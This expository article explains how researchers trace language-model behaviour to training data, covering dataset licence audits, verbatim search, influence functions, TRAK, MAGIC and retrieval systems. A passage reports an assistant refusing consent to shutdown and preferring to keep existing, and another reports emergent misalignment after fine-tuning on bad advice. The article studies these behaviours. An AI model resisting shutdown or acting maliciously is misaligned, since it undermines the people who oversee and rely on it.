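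Most of these errors are blank fields rather than false labels. In about three-quarters of the audit's disagreements with Hugging Face, the site listed no licence. The audit also counts a blank as too permissive if the dataset's creators had set a restriction. For 122 datasets, or just under 7 percent, Hugging Face showed a licence that allowed commercial use against the creators' terms. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence. A blank field at least gives an auditor a reason to look further, which a wrong entry doesn't.

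The original sources of the text were harder to recover, because records of them often disappeared after a few rounds of repackaging. Volunteers had to read about 500 academic papers to find them. Even then, 7 percent of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset makers had not disclosed.

A complete record may also lead to a source that an auditor cannot examine. About 45 percent of the datasets restricted to academic or non-commercial use were synthetic, meaning that a model, usually a large commercial one, had generated the text. If a model learned to warn parents about tetracycline from such a dataset, an auditor would trace the warning to the weights of another model, whose own training data may be secret.

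Apache Sourcelume is a recent attempt to stop records from getting lost. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) describes it as a layer for signing and publishing records on top of existing standards for describing datasets. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two kinds of record. One gives a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. The other lists the datasets used to train a model by permanent identifier, with the number of tokens from each, and the producer marks this list as complete, partial or undisclosed. Nierbeck and Goodyear compare the model's record to the list of ingredients that some software ships with.

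Nierbeck and Goodyear tried the dataset record on a public Danish training corpus, checking each dataset against the tables in the corpus's report, and demonstrated the model record on a tiny model. That is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't test whether a company with thousands of sources and a legal team would fill in the same form. Sourcelume does not certify that a record is true, and disclosure laws determine whether anyone has to publish one. Sourcelume gives each claim a fixed place and format, so a publisher who finds its own leaflets missing from a "complete" list can point to the specific claim that is wrong.

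Tracing a piece of a model's knowledge to its origin takes much more than a list of data sources. An auditor who learns that 2 percent of a model's tokens came from medical websites still has to search the text to find out whether any of those sites mentioned tetracycline.

### Searching trillions of words

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, lets anyone check the answers of the institute's own models against their training data. A user asks a question, and the tool highlights the parts of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works for a model whose training data, across all stages, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

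The tool first looks for spans of the answer that appear verbatim in the training data and aren't part of a longer match. A span can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half. An answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 possible spans, and comparing each with the whole corpus would take far too long.

The engineers avoid this with an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, and the array puts all the suffixes of the corpus in dictionary order. Imagine a corpus that consists of one sentence, "the drug can stain growing teeth for life". Its suffixes, in order, are:

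- can stain growing teeth for life
- drug can stain growing teeth for life
- for life
- growing teeth for life
- life
- stain growing teeth for life
- teeth for life
- the drug can stain growing teeth for life

Suppose a model answers "tetracycline can stain growing teeth in children". To find the longest match that starts at "can", the program looks up "can stain growing teeth in children", which would fall between the first and second lines of the list. Because the list is in dictionary order, the suffix that shares the most opening words with this text must be next to that position, so the program compares only the two neighbours. The first line shares four words and the second shares none, so the longest match is "can stain growing teeth". The program repeats this from every other word of the answer. It discards the matches that start at "stain", "growing" and "teeth" because they are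 contained in the longer one. The remaining words match nothing.

Looking up a phrase in a sorted list takes few steps because each comparison halves what is left to search. The engineers divided the index of trillions of tokens into 12 parts, and the program needs about 40 steps in each. It can run the lookups for different starting words at the same time.

A long answer usually has many matches in the corpus, and a lot of them are stock phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the smallest products, up to 5 percent of the answer's length in tokens. For an answer of 458 tokens, the limit is 23 spans. If five common tokens each make up one percent of the corpus, their product is 10⁻¹⁰. Three rare tokens at one in 100,000 each give 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter phrase ranks as rarer. The developers first tried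 keeping the longest spans, but this turned up less relevant documents.

For each span, the tool then fetches up to ten passages from the training data, chosen at random if there are more. It merges spans that overlap and passages from the same document, then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's question together with the model's answer. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and fetching the passages took an average of 4.46 seconds.

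In one example from its developers, OLMoTrace takes an answer containing the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair" and finds the phrase in the training data. The user can then open a document containing the phrase, read the surrounding text, and in most cases see the address of the original web page.

### What a match establishes

A match reliably shows that the words were in the training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) rebuilt the matching procedure and tested it on 360 passages from three training corpora. The procedure found the exact text every time and the source document in 357 cases. The other three passages occurred in more than ten documents, so it had retrieved different copies.

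Interpreting a match is much harder. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. In the one-sentence corpus above, the match is perfect, but a reader can see that the source doesn't support the answer, because it never mentions children and "the drug" it describes might not be tetracycline. In the Space Needle case, the reader may well find that the document supports the claim. That would be corroborative attribution, but it would not show that the document caused the answer.

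The ranking is only a rough guide to which documents are worth reading. When Liu and colleagues had a language model grade the results, it rated 63 percent of the top-ranked documents relevant and the rest off topic or too general.

Most of what a model writes matches its training data only in short spans. Barmina and colleagues had three models continue short sentences that did not occur in their training data. The longest span that a continuation shared with the data averaged between 13 and 18 tokens, roughly a clause. When the prompt was the opening of a real training document, the average rose to between 25 and 32. Some of the outputs that matched completely were phrases like "Thank you!". A long, unusual match is therefore worth an auditor's attention, but an answer made of short matches could have come from almost anywhere.

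### When the words change

Exact matching may also miss a source that a model reuses with different wording. In programming, people often keep the structure of a piece of code but rename its identifiers, the names given to variables and functions. If the source has the line `total = price * quantity` and a model writes `cost = price * quantity`, the longest match is only `= price * quantity`, which thousands of files contain.

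Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured the effect of renaming. They cut fragments out of 100,000 code files, replaced some of the repeated words with random strings, and checked how high each search method ranked the original file. Their score is the average of one divided by the rank, so a method that always ranks the right file second gets 50 percent. With fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace's method scored 44.3 percent and their own scored 89.6 percent. Their method uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar files, then compares many short, overlapping pieces of code, so a changed name affects only the pieces that contain it. With fragments of seven tokens, OLMoTrace's method did better, by 26.1 percent to 10.5, because such short fragments seldom contain a renamed word.

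The gap at 60 tokens may be slightly overstated, because the score of 89.6 appears to come from a run in which only half the fragments went through the renaming step, while the test of OLMoTrace used renamed code. But the explanation is convincing, and the scores for longer fragments fit it. The test is also better evidence about search than about models. The researchers cut the fragments from the files, so they knew the right answer, which nobody knows for code that a model has written. They describe their tool as finding candidate sources and do not claim that it can show whether a model memorized one.

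Searching by similarity causes the opposite problem, since it can return documents that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. Suppose an auditor wants to know where a model got the age limit of eight for tetracycline. A search will easily find pages about tetracycline and children's teeth, but a page that never gives an age can't be the source of the number.

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) describes a test built around this distinction. The researchers had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, then trained nine open models further on them. The models could not have learned these facts anywhere else. For each article, the researchers also produced "anti-documents", which keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but omit or alter the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method that only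 detects resemblance will rank an anti-document highly.

They then asked the models questions and had each search method list the ten most likely sources. For plainly worded questions, the best of eleven existing methods included a true source 55.7 percent of the time. A ranking program the researchers trained, using anti-documents as examples of wrong answers, did so 77.2 percent of the time. Across all question styles, including questions framed as role-play or buried in irrelevant text, the averages were 37.3 percent for the best existing method and 52.2 percent for the trained program. When questions approached their subject indirectly, even the trained program found a true source only 17.7 percent of the time.

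A document can resemble an answer without supporting it, and a program can learn to tell the difference to some degree. The program learned from thousands of answers whose source the researchers knew because they had planted it. No developer has such a list of answers and sources for an ordinary corpus, which may contain a million times as many documents, with the same fact appearing in thousands of them. Li and colleagues also caution that a document's high rank does not show that it caused the answer.

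### Choices that never appear in the text

A search tool can look up moral judgements in the training data as easily as dates, but the model may have acquired a value through a decision about the data that isn't recorded in any of the documents. Suppose a company's labelling guideline tells annotators, the people who compare and grade answers, to prefer replies that send parents to a doctor. They mark several thousand pairs of answers accordingly, and the model becomes cautious about children's medicines. An auditor who had all the pairs but not the guideline could see the pattern in the annotators' choices, but could not tell whether the company had asked for it or it reflected the annotators' own preferences.

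A filter that deletes every page containing a word on a list is a hand-written rule, similar to those in MYCIN. A filter meant to remove forums about drug abuse may also delete pages where parents compare side effects. A model trained on what remains might treat every question about a drug as suspicious, and searching the published corpus would not reveal the reason, because the relevant pages are gone. The datasheet question about whether the raw data was kept matters because an auditor with the raw data and the filter can run the filter again and read what it removes.

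*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) includes a template for recording such decisions before data collection starts. Designers fill in what the dataset is not for, whose needs they asked about, and how they resolved conflicts. In the tetracycline case, they might write that paediatricians wanted the model to explain the exception for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, that lawyers wanted it to give no drug advice at all, and that the lawyers prevailed. That entry would explain more about the model's behaviour than the ten thousand documents the decision affected.

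Some of the choices that shape a dataset are not deliberate. Mahari and colleagues found that the datasets in their audit mainly represent speakers of English and Western European languages. They also found that even text in the languages of poorer countries almost always came from North American or European creators and websites, though they say this is difficult to measure precisely. Probably nobody decided to favor those sources. People compiled what was easy to get, and each of them could have filled in a datasheet truthfully without mentioning the overall skew.

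### Testing a suspected origin

Researchers can use records and searches of training data to identify where a behaviour may have come from, but they often cannot confirm it this way. Defenders of open data can reply that publishing the data lets anyone test the suspected origin, including people the developer would never have hired.

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) examined which parts of the pretraining data for a version of Olmo 3 support reasoning about social situations and which support reasoning about science. Influence scores for single documents were too noisy, so Riedl sorted the documents into 576 groups by topic and format and added up the scores in each. The two abilities drew on clearly different groups, and literature was important for social reasoning. Riedl then used unlearning, which is further training that pushes a model away from chosen material.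 Unlearning high-scoring topics such as literature hurt performance on the test of the corresponding ability more than unlearning randomly chosen text did.

The experiment tested a hypothesis about origin and could have refuted it. It falls short of a full removal test, and Riedl calls it only a partial validation, since a model that has unlearned literature is not the same as one that was never trained on it. But the code, scores and saved models are public, so a sceptic can choose different groups or pay to retrain a model without the novels.

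An open corpus can also rule out an origin, which takes less work than confirming one. If a publisher accuses a developer of training on one of its leaflets, and a complete index contains neither the leaflet nor any sentence from it, the accusation fails. Barmina and colleagues had to exclude most models with downloadable weights from their experiments because complete training data wasn't available. Complete indexes also require a lot of computing and storage. Indexing the pretraining data of Olmo 3 alone took them between 60,000 and 70,000 hours of processor time and produced an index of 52 terabytes.

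## The case for calculating how each training example changed the weights

A search of the training data can find pages that resemble an answer, but it can't show that any of them affected the model. The weights contain no record of their sources either. Each training step changes them slightly, and the final weights combine all these changes.

Training is a calculation, so repeating it with the same data in the same order, the same starting weights and the same random choices should produce the same model. This means there is a definite answer to what a model would have been like without a given page. Leaving the page out and training again would reveal it, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of pages. Researchers in training data attribution, the study of how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, try to estimate the answer without retraining. The strongest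 argument for their approach is that a training example may share no words with the behaviour it influences. If a model became cautious about children's medicines partly by reading novels about careless doctors, searching the training data for a drug name such as "tetracycline" would not find the novels.

### The influence function

Many of these methods start from the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to measure how strongly one observation affects an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) introduced it to deep learning. There, the influence function gives the rate at which a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more.

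Suppose there are *n* training examples, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ. The loss L(*z*, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts example *z*, and training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. Training then minimizes

(1/*n*) Σ L(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε L(*z*, θ)

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the quantity rises as that weight increases. At the lowest point the total is flat in every direction, so its gradient is zero:

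(1/*n*) Σ ∇L(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(*z*, θ) = 0

This has to remain true as ε rises from zero. The extra example adds ∇L(*z*, θ) to the left-hand side for each unit of ε, so the weights have to move until the average gradient has changed by the opposite amount. The Hessian, H, gives the size of that change. It is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, recording how the slope of the average loss in one weight changes as the other weight moves. Therefore

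H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(*z*, θ) = 0, which gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

An auditor wants to know about a behaviour *f*, such as the probability of a warning about tetracycline. Multiplying the movement of each weight by the effect of that weight on *f*, and adding up the results, gives the influence function:

d*f*/dε = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

The last term, ∇L(*z*, θ), is the direction in which the weights would move to predict *z* worse. The minus sign reverses it, because counting an example more heavily in training makes the model predict it better. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, adjusts for the rest of the data. The weights move only a little in directions where the average loss rises steeply, because moving further would make the model predict the other examples worse, and they move a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient ∇*f* measures how much the behaviour depends on the weights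 that moved. A page therefore has a large influence on the warning if its gradient is large for weights that can move easily and that strongly affect the warning.

Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing it corresponds to ε = −1/*n*. Multiplying the influence by −1/*n* estimates how much removing the example would change the behaviour. This change can be positive or negative. For example, removing a page that gives the wrong age limit should make the right answer more likely.

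### A model with one weight

Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 as the training set, and a model that always predicts the same number θ. If the loss is the squared error, (θ − *x*)², the best prediction is the mean, which is 4. The formula can estimate what the model would predict without the 10:

- The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12.
- The Hessian of the average loss is 2.
- The behaviour is the prediction itself, so its gradient is 1.

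The influence is −1 × ½ × (−12) = 6. Removing the example means setting ε = −1/4, so the estimated change is −1.5 and the estimated prediction is 2.5. The true prediction after removal is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The estimate falls short because the formula extends the slope at ε = 0 in a straight line, while the exact prediction, 4 + 6ε/(1 + ε), follows a curve. The denominator shrinks as the 10 loses weight, because less data remains to hold the prediction in place. The formula still uses the Hessian for all four numbers, so it treats the prediction as harder to move than it is.

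For a single example, this error becomes negligible as the dataset grows. With *n* numbers, the estimated change is too small by a fraction 1/*n*, which is a quarter here and a millionth in a dataset of a million. The error is larger for groups. Adding the influences of the 3 and the 10 gives a prediction of 2.75 with both removed, while the true answer is 1.5. The estimate captures only half the change because half the data is gone. An auditor will often care about groups, since a model may learn the same fact from many pages. In a neural network, the curve can also bend in less predictable ways.

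The formula ranks the examples in the right order. Removing 1, 2, 3 or 10 on its own changes the prediction by an estimated +0.75, +0.5, +0.25 or −1.5, while the true changes are about +1, +0.67, +0.33 and −2. Every estimate is three-quarters of the true change, so an auditor who only wanted to know which example to look at first would choose correctly.

### What goes wrong in a language model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the formula to models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest networks previously tried had 300 million. The full Hessian for their biggest model would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store or invert.

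The Hessian may not have an inverse. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, but developers usually stop before that, and many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced the Hessian with a related table, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never represents downward curvature, and added a small constant to its diagonal. This addition, called damping, penalizes large changes to the weights.

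With these changes, the formula instead estimates how the finished model would shift if it had to fit one example better while staying close to its present weights and predictions. Grosse and colleagues expected it to miss larger reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Only retraining can show how well this local estimate predicts the effect of removing data.

The formula also needs the gradient of the loss on every candidate example. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a simple search would have to repeat the work for every question. One way to reduce the cost is to compute gradients only for the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the question. But this discards passages that have little wording in common with the question,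 which are the ones influence functions are supposed to be good at finding.

The other way is to process many questions together. The gradient on a training passage doesn't depend on the question, so a program can compute it once and compare it with the gradients for hundreds of questions before moving to the next passage. Those question gradients are enormous and hard to hold in memory all at once, but Grosse and colleagues found that heavy compression caused negligible error in the scores. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

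### Making the calculation smaller

Grosse and colleagues approximated the inverse Hessian using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). This method treats each layer as independent of the others. Within a layer, it assumes that the signals coming in from the previous layer are unrelated to the error signals coming back from the next one. The layer's part of the Hessian can then be approximated using two small matrices, one for each kind of signal. Finally, the method corrects this approximation by measuring how much the gradients vary along the main directions these matrices identify.

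A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block of the Hessian would have 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores only about 21 million numbers, or 5.25 per weight. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same ratio for layers of this shape. An engineer can compute these numbers once per model and reuse them for every question.

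Bao and colleagues also extended the method to post-trained models. A hospital's assistant is fine-tuned, but it probably learned most of what it can state about tetracycline in pretraining. Their formula has two inverse Hessians, one for each stage, and assumes that fine-tuning left the weights close to their pretrained values. On their test of tracing facts, it outperformed the single-stage version.

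TRAK instead shrinks the gradients. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) explains that TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers, which a program can store and reuse for later questions. This works because influence scores depend on how closely two gradients line up, and a random projection roughly preserves that alignment.

TrackStar uses projected gradients on a much larger scale. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes its use on models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Storing a full gradient for every passage would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ numbers for the largest model. TrackStar indexes the shorter projected gradients instead, so it can score every passage against a question without first filtering for shared words. The computation it needs grows in proportion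 to the size of the model and of the dataset.

### Following the training run

The methods so far use only the finished model. TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A training step on example *z* moves the weights by −η∇L(*z*, θ), where the learning rate η sets the step size. This changes a behaviour *f* by about −η ∇*f* · ∇L(*z*, θ). TracIn adds up such products over the saved checkpoints. It doesn't need a Hessian, but it does need the checkpoints, which few developers publish. It also doesn't account for how later training changes the effect of a step. If a model learned the wrong age limit from one page and a later page corrected it, TracIn would assign influence to both pages without calculating how the second changed the effect of the first.

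*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does include these later effects. Its program starts from the finished model and works back through every training step. At each step, it calculates how the examples used and the model's state before the step affected the final behaviour. Adding up the contributions gives the exact influence function for the training run, with no approximate Hessian. The program cannot store every intermediate state of a long run, so it saves a few and recomputes the rest as needed.

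Ilyas and Engstrom also fix all the randomness in training, including the starting weights and the order of the data. This lets MAGIC estimate how a particular model would have behaved if its training data had been different, which is what a hospital wants to know about the model it uses. Most earlier methods estimate how models trained on the changed data would behave on average.

For each question, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small image classifier, that means about 15 minutes on one processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom found EK-FAC and TRAK 20 to 100 times slower for a single question. With many questions, MAGIC becomes the slower method, because it has to repeat its work for each one while the computation the other two need stays roughly constant.

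The method also requires smooth training, meaning that counting an example slightly more or less changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found they could often solve this by training normally for a few hundred steps and tracing only the steps after that, but the scores then leave out the earliest data.

### Retraining, sampling and working backwards

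To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record how each behaves, and fit a simple formula that predicts the behaviour from which examples were included. The formula usually gives each example a number and adds up the numbers for the examples included. Deng and colleagues class datamodels as simulators because they stand in for the whole process of training and testing. Since the formula is fitted to the results of real removals, this method doesn't require differentiating through training or making assumptions about the Hessian. But 300 full training runs of the largest Olmo 3 model, at $2.75 million each, would cost $825 million, and a good datamodel might need many more runs.

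Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with random sampling. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, add random noise to the weights and let them wander near their trained values, favouring places where the loss stays low. At thousands of points along the way, they record the loss on each training example and the behaviour of interest. The influence of an example is

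−Cov(L(*z*, θ), *f*(θ))

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. In the example with four numbers, sampling produces predictions scattered around 4. Those above 4 are closer to 10, so the loss on the 10 falls as the prediction rises. The covariance works out at −1.5, which again implies that the model would predict 2.5 without the 10.

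The sampling method can score single tokens as easily as whole passages. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues found strong links between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". For their largest models, the method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 passages against 18 questions. Accuracy is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how to choose the best sampler settings, especially in language models. In slides for a conference presentation of the same work, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the method's present limits as about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens, and that many tokens is a tiny fraction of a modern pretraining corpus.

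Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the procedure by starting with an answer the model has generated. They make two copies of the model and train one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. Then they compare the two copies' loss on each training passage. The passages with the largest differences are the suspected sources. This relies on the hypothesis that if learning an answer changes how well a model predicts a passage, then learning the passage changed how likely the answer was. The method only needs the loss on each training passage, which takes much less computation than a gradient.

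### The linear datamodelling score

Researchers usually compare these methods by their linear datamodelling score, which measures how well the estimates order the results of real retraining. To calculate it for one question, they

1. choose many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, to remove;
2. retrain the model without each subset and record the behaviour;
3. add up the estimated influences of the examples in each subset to predict the same behaviour;
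4. rank the subsets by predicted behaviour and by actual behaviour, and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The final score is the average over many questions.

The score ignores errors of scale. If someone removes two numbers at a time from 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence function predicts only half of each change in the mean, but it ranks all six pairs correctly and scores a perfect 1. The score also tests random removals, while most auditors want to know what would happen without all the pages on a subject. Removing a random one percent of a corpus would leave about 99 percent of those pages in place.

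By this measure, MAGIC scores much higher than earlier methods on the small models where researchers have tried it. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets containing one percent of the training data and report scores of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion weights. The best earlier method scored about 0.25 on the image classifier, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing on the language model. MAGIC's score falls as the subsets grow, for the same reason that the estimate for the four numbers got worse when both the 3 and the 10 were missing. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no method that simply adds up influences could do much better for small removals.

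Each question still takes a lot of computation. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce it by having each backward pass through training measure a weighted mixture of many questions. With 50 passes for 500 questions, their best method scored 0.39 on fine-tuning a language model with 92 million weights, against 0.995 for MAGIC with all 500 passes. Using the 50 passes for 50 individual questions and estimating the rest from the results scored 0.27. Mixing the questions therefore helps, but using a tenth of the passes still lowers the score by about 60%.

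### What tracing has found

Grosse and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used influence functions to study how models generalize. In their best-known example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks if it consents to being shut down. The assistant says it does not consent and would prefer to continue existing and learning. The researchers looked for the pretraining passages that most increased the probability of this reply.

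For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages were connected to the reply mainly by shared words. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which the spaceship computer Hal counts down to an engine firing while the crew prepare to leave him behind. Another described a man dying of thirst in the desert. Both passages are about something facing its end, as the reply is, though they share little of its wording.

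Grosse and colleagues think imitation explains the reply better than a plan to avoid being shut down, because the training examples with the most influence on this kind of role-playing showed similar behaviour. The evidence is limited because the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores came from a model that had only been pretrained. If fine-tuning had created a preference for not being shut down, this search could not have found its source.

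The same shift from shared words to shared ideas appeared in arithmetic and across languages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the most influential training passage for an arithmetic problem about clips was an unrelated text containing the word "clip" in the small model, but an explanation of how to solve a similar problem in the large one. The researchers also translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish. English passages that had influenced the original also influenced the translations, much more strongly in larger models. An auditor who searched only Korean text for the source of a Korean answer could therefore miss an English source.

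Influence was also spread out. A small fraction of passages accounted for most of it, but a typical answer could not be explained by just a handful. Surprisingly, a passage's influence depended on its word order. When a model was prompted for the name of the first president of the United States, a passage had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. A sentence that named George Washington before his office had almost no effect. If the same holds for medicine, a leaflet that mentions tetracycline before children under eight would do little to help a model that is given the age and has to supply the drug.

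Influence scores and text searches can disagree even about plain facts. In the TrackStar study, the most influential passages often did not state the fact. An auditor who wants a page that supports the age limit for tetracycline should therefore use an ordinary text search. An auditor who wants to know what moved the model towards answering "eight" should use influence scores, which may pick out pages that never mention the limit.

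Ordinary search can still find the training passages that influenced an answer when the answer is a simple fact. Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts, had it write sentences, and measured how much one further training step on a suspected source changed the probability of each sentence. The single passage that the BM25 search formula ranked highest had a larger effect than the one their own method chose. In a model trained on old books, where sentences differed more in style than in facts, their method did much better than BM25 once they used five or more passages. That makes sense if a model picks up an author's style from many pages that share few distinctive words.

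*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) attributes models' reasoning to documents that demonstrate procedures. Suppose a parent asks how much medicine to give a child who weighs 19 kilograms. The exact answer may not appear in the training data, but thousands of pages show how to multiply a dose per kilogram by a weight. Those pages could include veterinary manuals and school worksheets, which an auditor looking for medical sources would probably exclude.

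### Tracing a part of the network

An auditor can also replace the behaviour *f* with a measurement taken inside the model to investigate which training data created a particular mechanism. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely to follow. This helps a model copy a drug name or an age limit from a leaflet it has just retrieved.

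Chen, Luo and Pan measured how well a head did this job and used EK-FAC to calculate how each training example affected the measurement, counting only the weights inside that head. They studied four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, during the part of training when induction heads appear. The top ten percent of examples contributed up to half of the total influence.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were repetitive text that a person might have deleted as junk, including markup, database entries, mathematical typesetting and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Someone searching for the origin of a model's ability to copy from a leaflet would be unlikely to look there.

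The researchers then tested the scores by retraining. Removing high-scoring examples, at most ten percent of the data in that stretch, made the induction heads develop more slowly, and repeating those examples made them develop faster. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples made little difference. The researchers also had a language model write programs that generated new text with the same repetitive patterns. Adding this text raised the final induction scores by about 10 to 16 percent across the four models.

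These interventions changed when the heads appeared more than whether they appeared. Models with and without the high-scoring examples eventually reached similar levels, and induction heads kept developing even when the researchers blocked 95 percent of the examples in one stretch of training. The earlier *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly reports that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept. An auditor could therefore truthfully say both that junk text helped create the model's copying ability and that the model would have acquired it without that text.

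Chen, Luo and Pan also traced induction heads in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but retraining those models was too expensive, so they could only inspect the top examples. At any model size, their method counts only the direct effect of data on the chosen component and ignores effects that arrive through earlier parts of the network.

### Tracing a tendency

A single answer is a poor target if an auditor wants to explain a general tendency, such as flattering users, because the influence function may pick out passages that share phrases with that answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Researchers can find a direction that tends to become active when a model flatters people, for example, and another for malicious behaviour. The method estimates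 how each training example affects activity along a chosen direction by using the gradient of that activity in the formula instead of the gradient for one answer.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after a model trains on narrow bad examples. They used four fine-tuning datasets: bad medical advice, insecure code, offensive or abnormal opinions, and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They scored every example, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model and had another model rate how malicious its answers were. Removing the examples made the answers much less malicious in every case, and Concept Influence did better than the standard influence function.

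The medical dataset is the most worrying of the four for a hospital. An assistant fine-tuned on a few thousand bad answers about drugs might become hostile in conversations unrelated to medicine. An auditor who searched the fine-tuning data for hostile text could find nothing, but an influence score could lead them to the drug advice.

Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, about as long as a standard influence function, which took 1,161. Kowal and colleagues showed mathematically that much simpler scores approximate Concept Influence. The fastest, Vector Filter, runs each example through the model and measures how far its activations point in the chosen direction. It took 57 seconds and, in many of the tests, did about as well as the standard influence function.

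Vector Filter is fast, but it measures only how the model represents an example, so it can give a high score to a flattering answer that the model would have written anyway. Training on that answer would teach the model very little. A slower version, which took 142 seconds, deals with this by having the model write its own answer to the same prompt and scoring the difference between the two.

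## The case for keeping knowledge where it can be looked up or removed

Auditors need influence scores because training mixes everything a model learns into the same weights. Some engineers would rather keep facts in documents or in a removable part of the network, and use the shared weights for general skills such as reading and summarising. A hospital whose assistant worked this way could see that its advice on tetracycline came from a particular leaflet. The hospital could then check the leaflet's date, correct the leaflet when the guidance changes, and delete it if it is wrong.

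In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, written for Creative Commons, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) argue that AI systems have already moved toward looking up knowledge. The first chatbots built on language models could draw only on their training. Many now fetch web pages or a user's own files before they answer, and can link a claim to a page. Hardinges and Bejan therefore attribute a chatbot's failure to credit sources more to its designers' choices than to a limit of the technology. They also cite a study in which more than 30 percent of responses from leading search-enabled models gave no sources.

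Knowledge that can be looked up or removed can't be completely separated from what a network learns in training. To read a leaflet warning that tetracycline can stain children's teeth, a network must already have learned what antibiotics and children are, and the text it learned this from probably also mentioned the staining.

### From question to citation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to connect a model to a retrieval corpus. When a parent asks whether a six-year-old can take tetracycline, a typical system works like this:

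1. Before anyone asks anything, a program has split the documents into short passages and built an index of them.
2. The system turns the question into a search query, such as "tetracycline children age".
3. A fast search picks out candidate passages, and a slower program ranks them more carefully.
4. The system puts the best few passages, each with a number, into the model's input along with the question.
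5. The model writes an answer. The passages and the weights both affect every token.
6. The model, or a separate program, attaches passage numbers to the statements in the answer.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues used a system of this kind in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and began each with the page's title, so that a passage about "the drug" would still include the drug's name. For each question, the BM25 formula selected 30 passages and a neural ranking program chose the best five. These went to Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained for this kind of work. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote the answer twice, first without citations and then with them.

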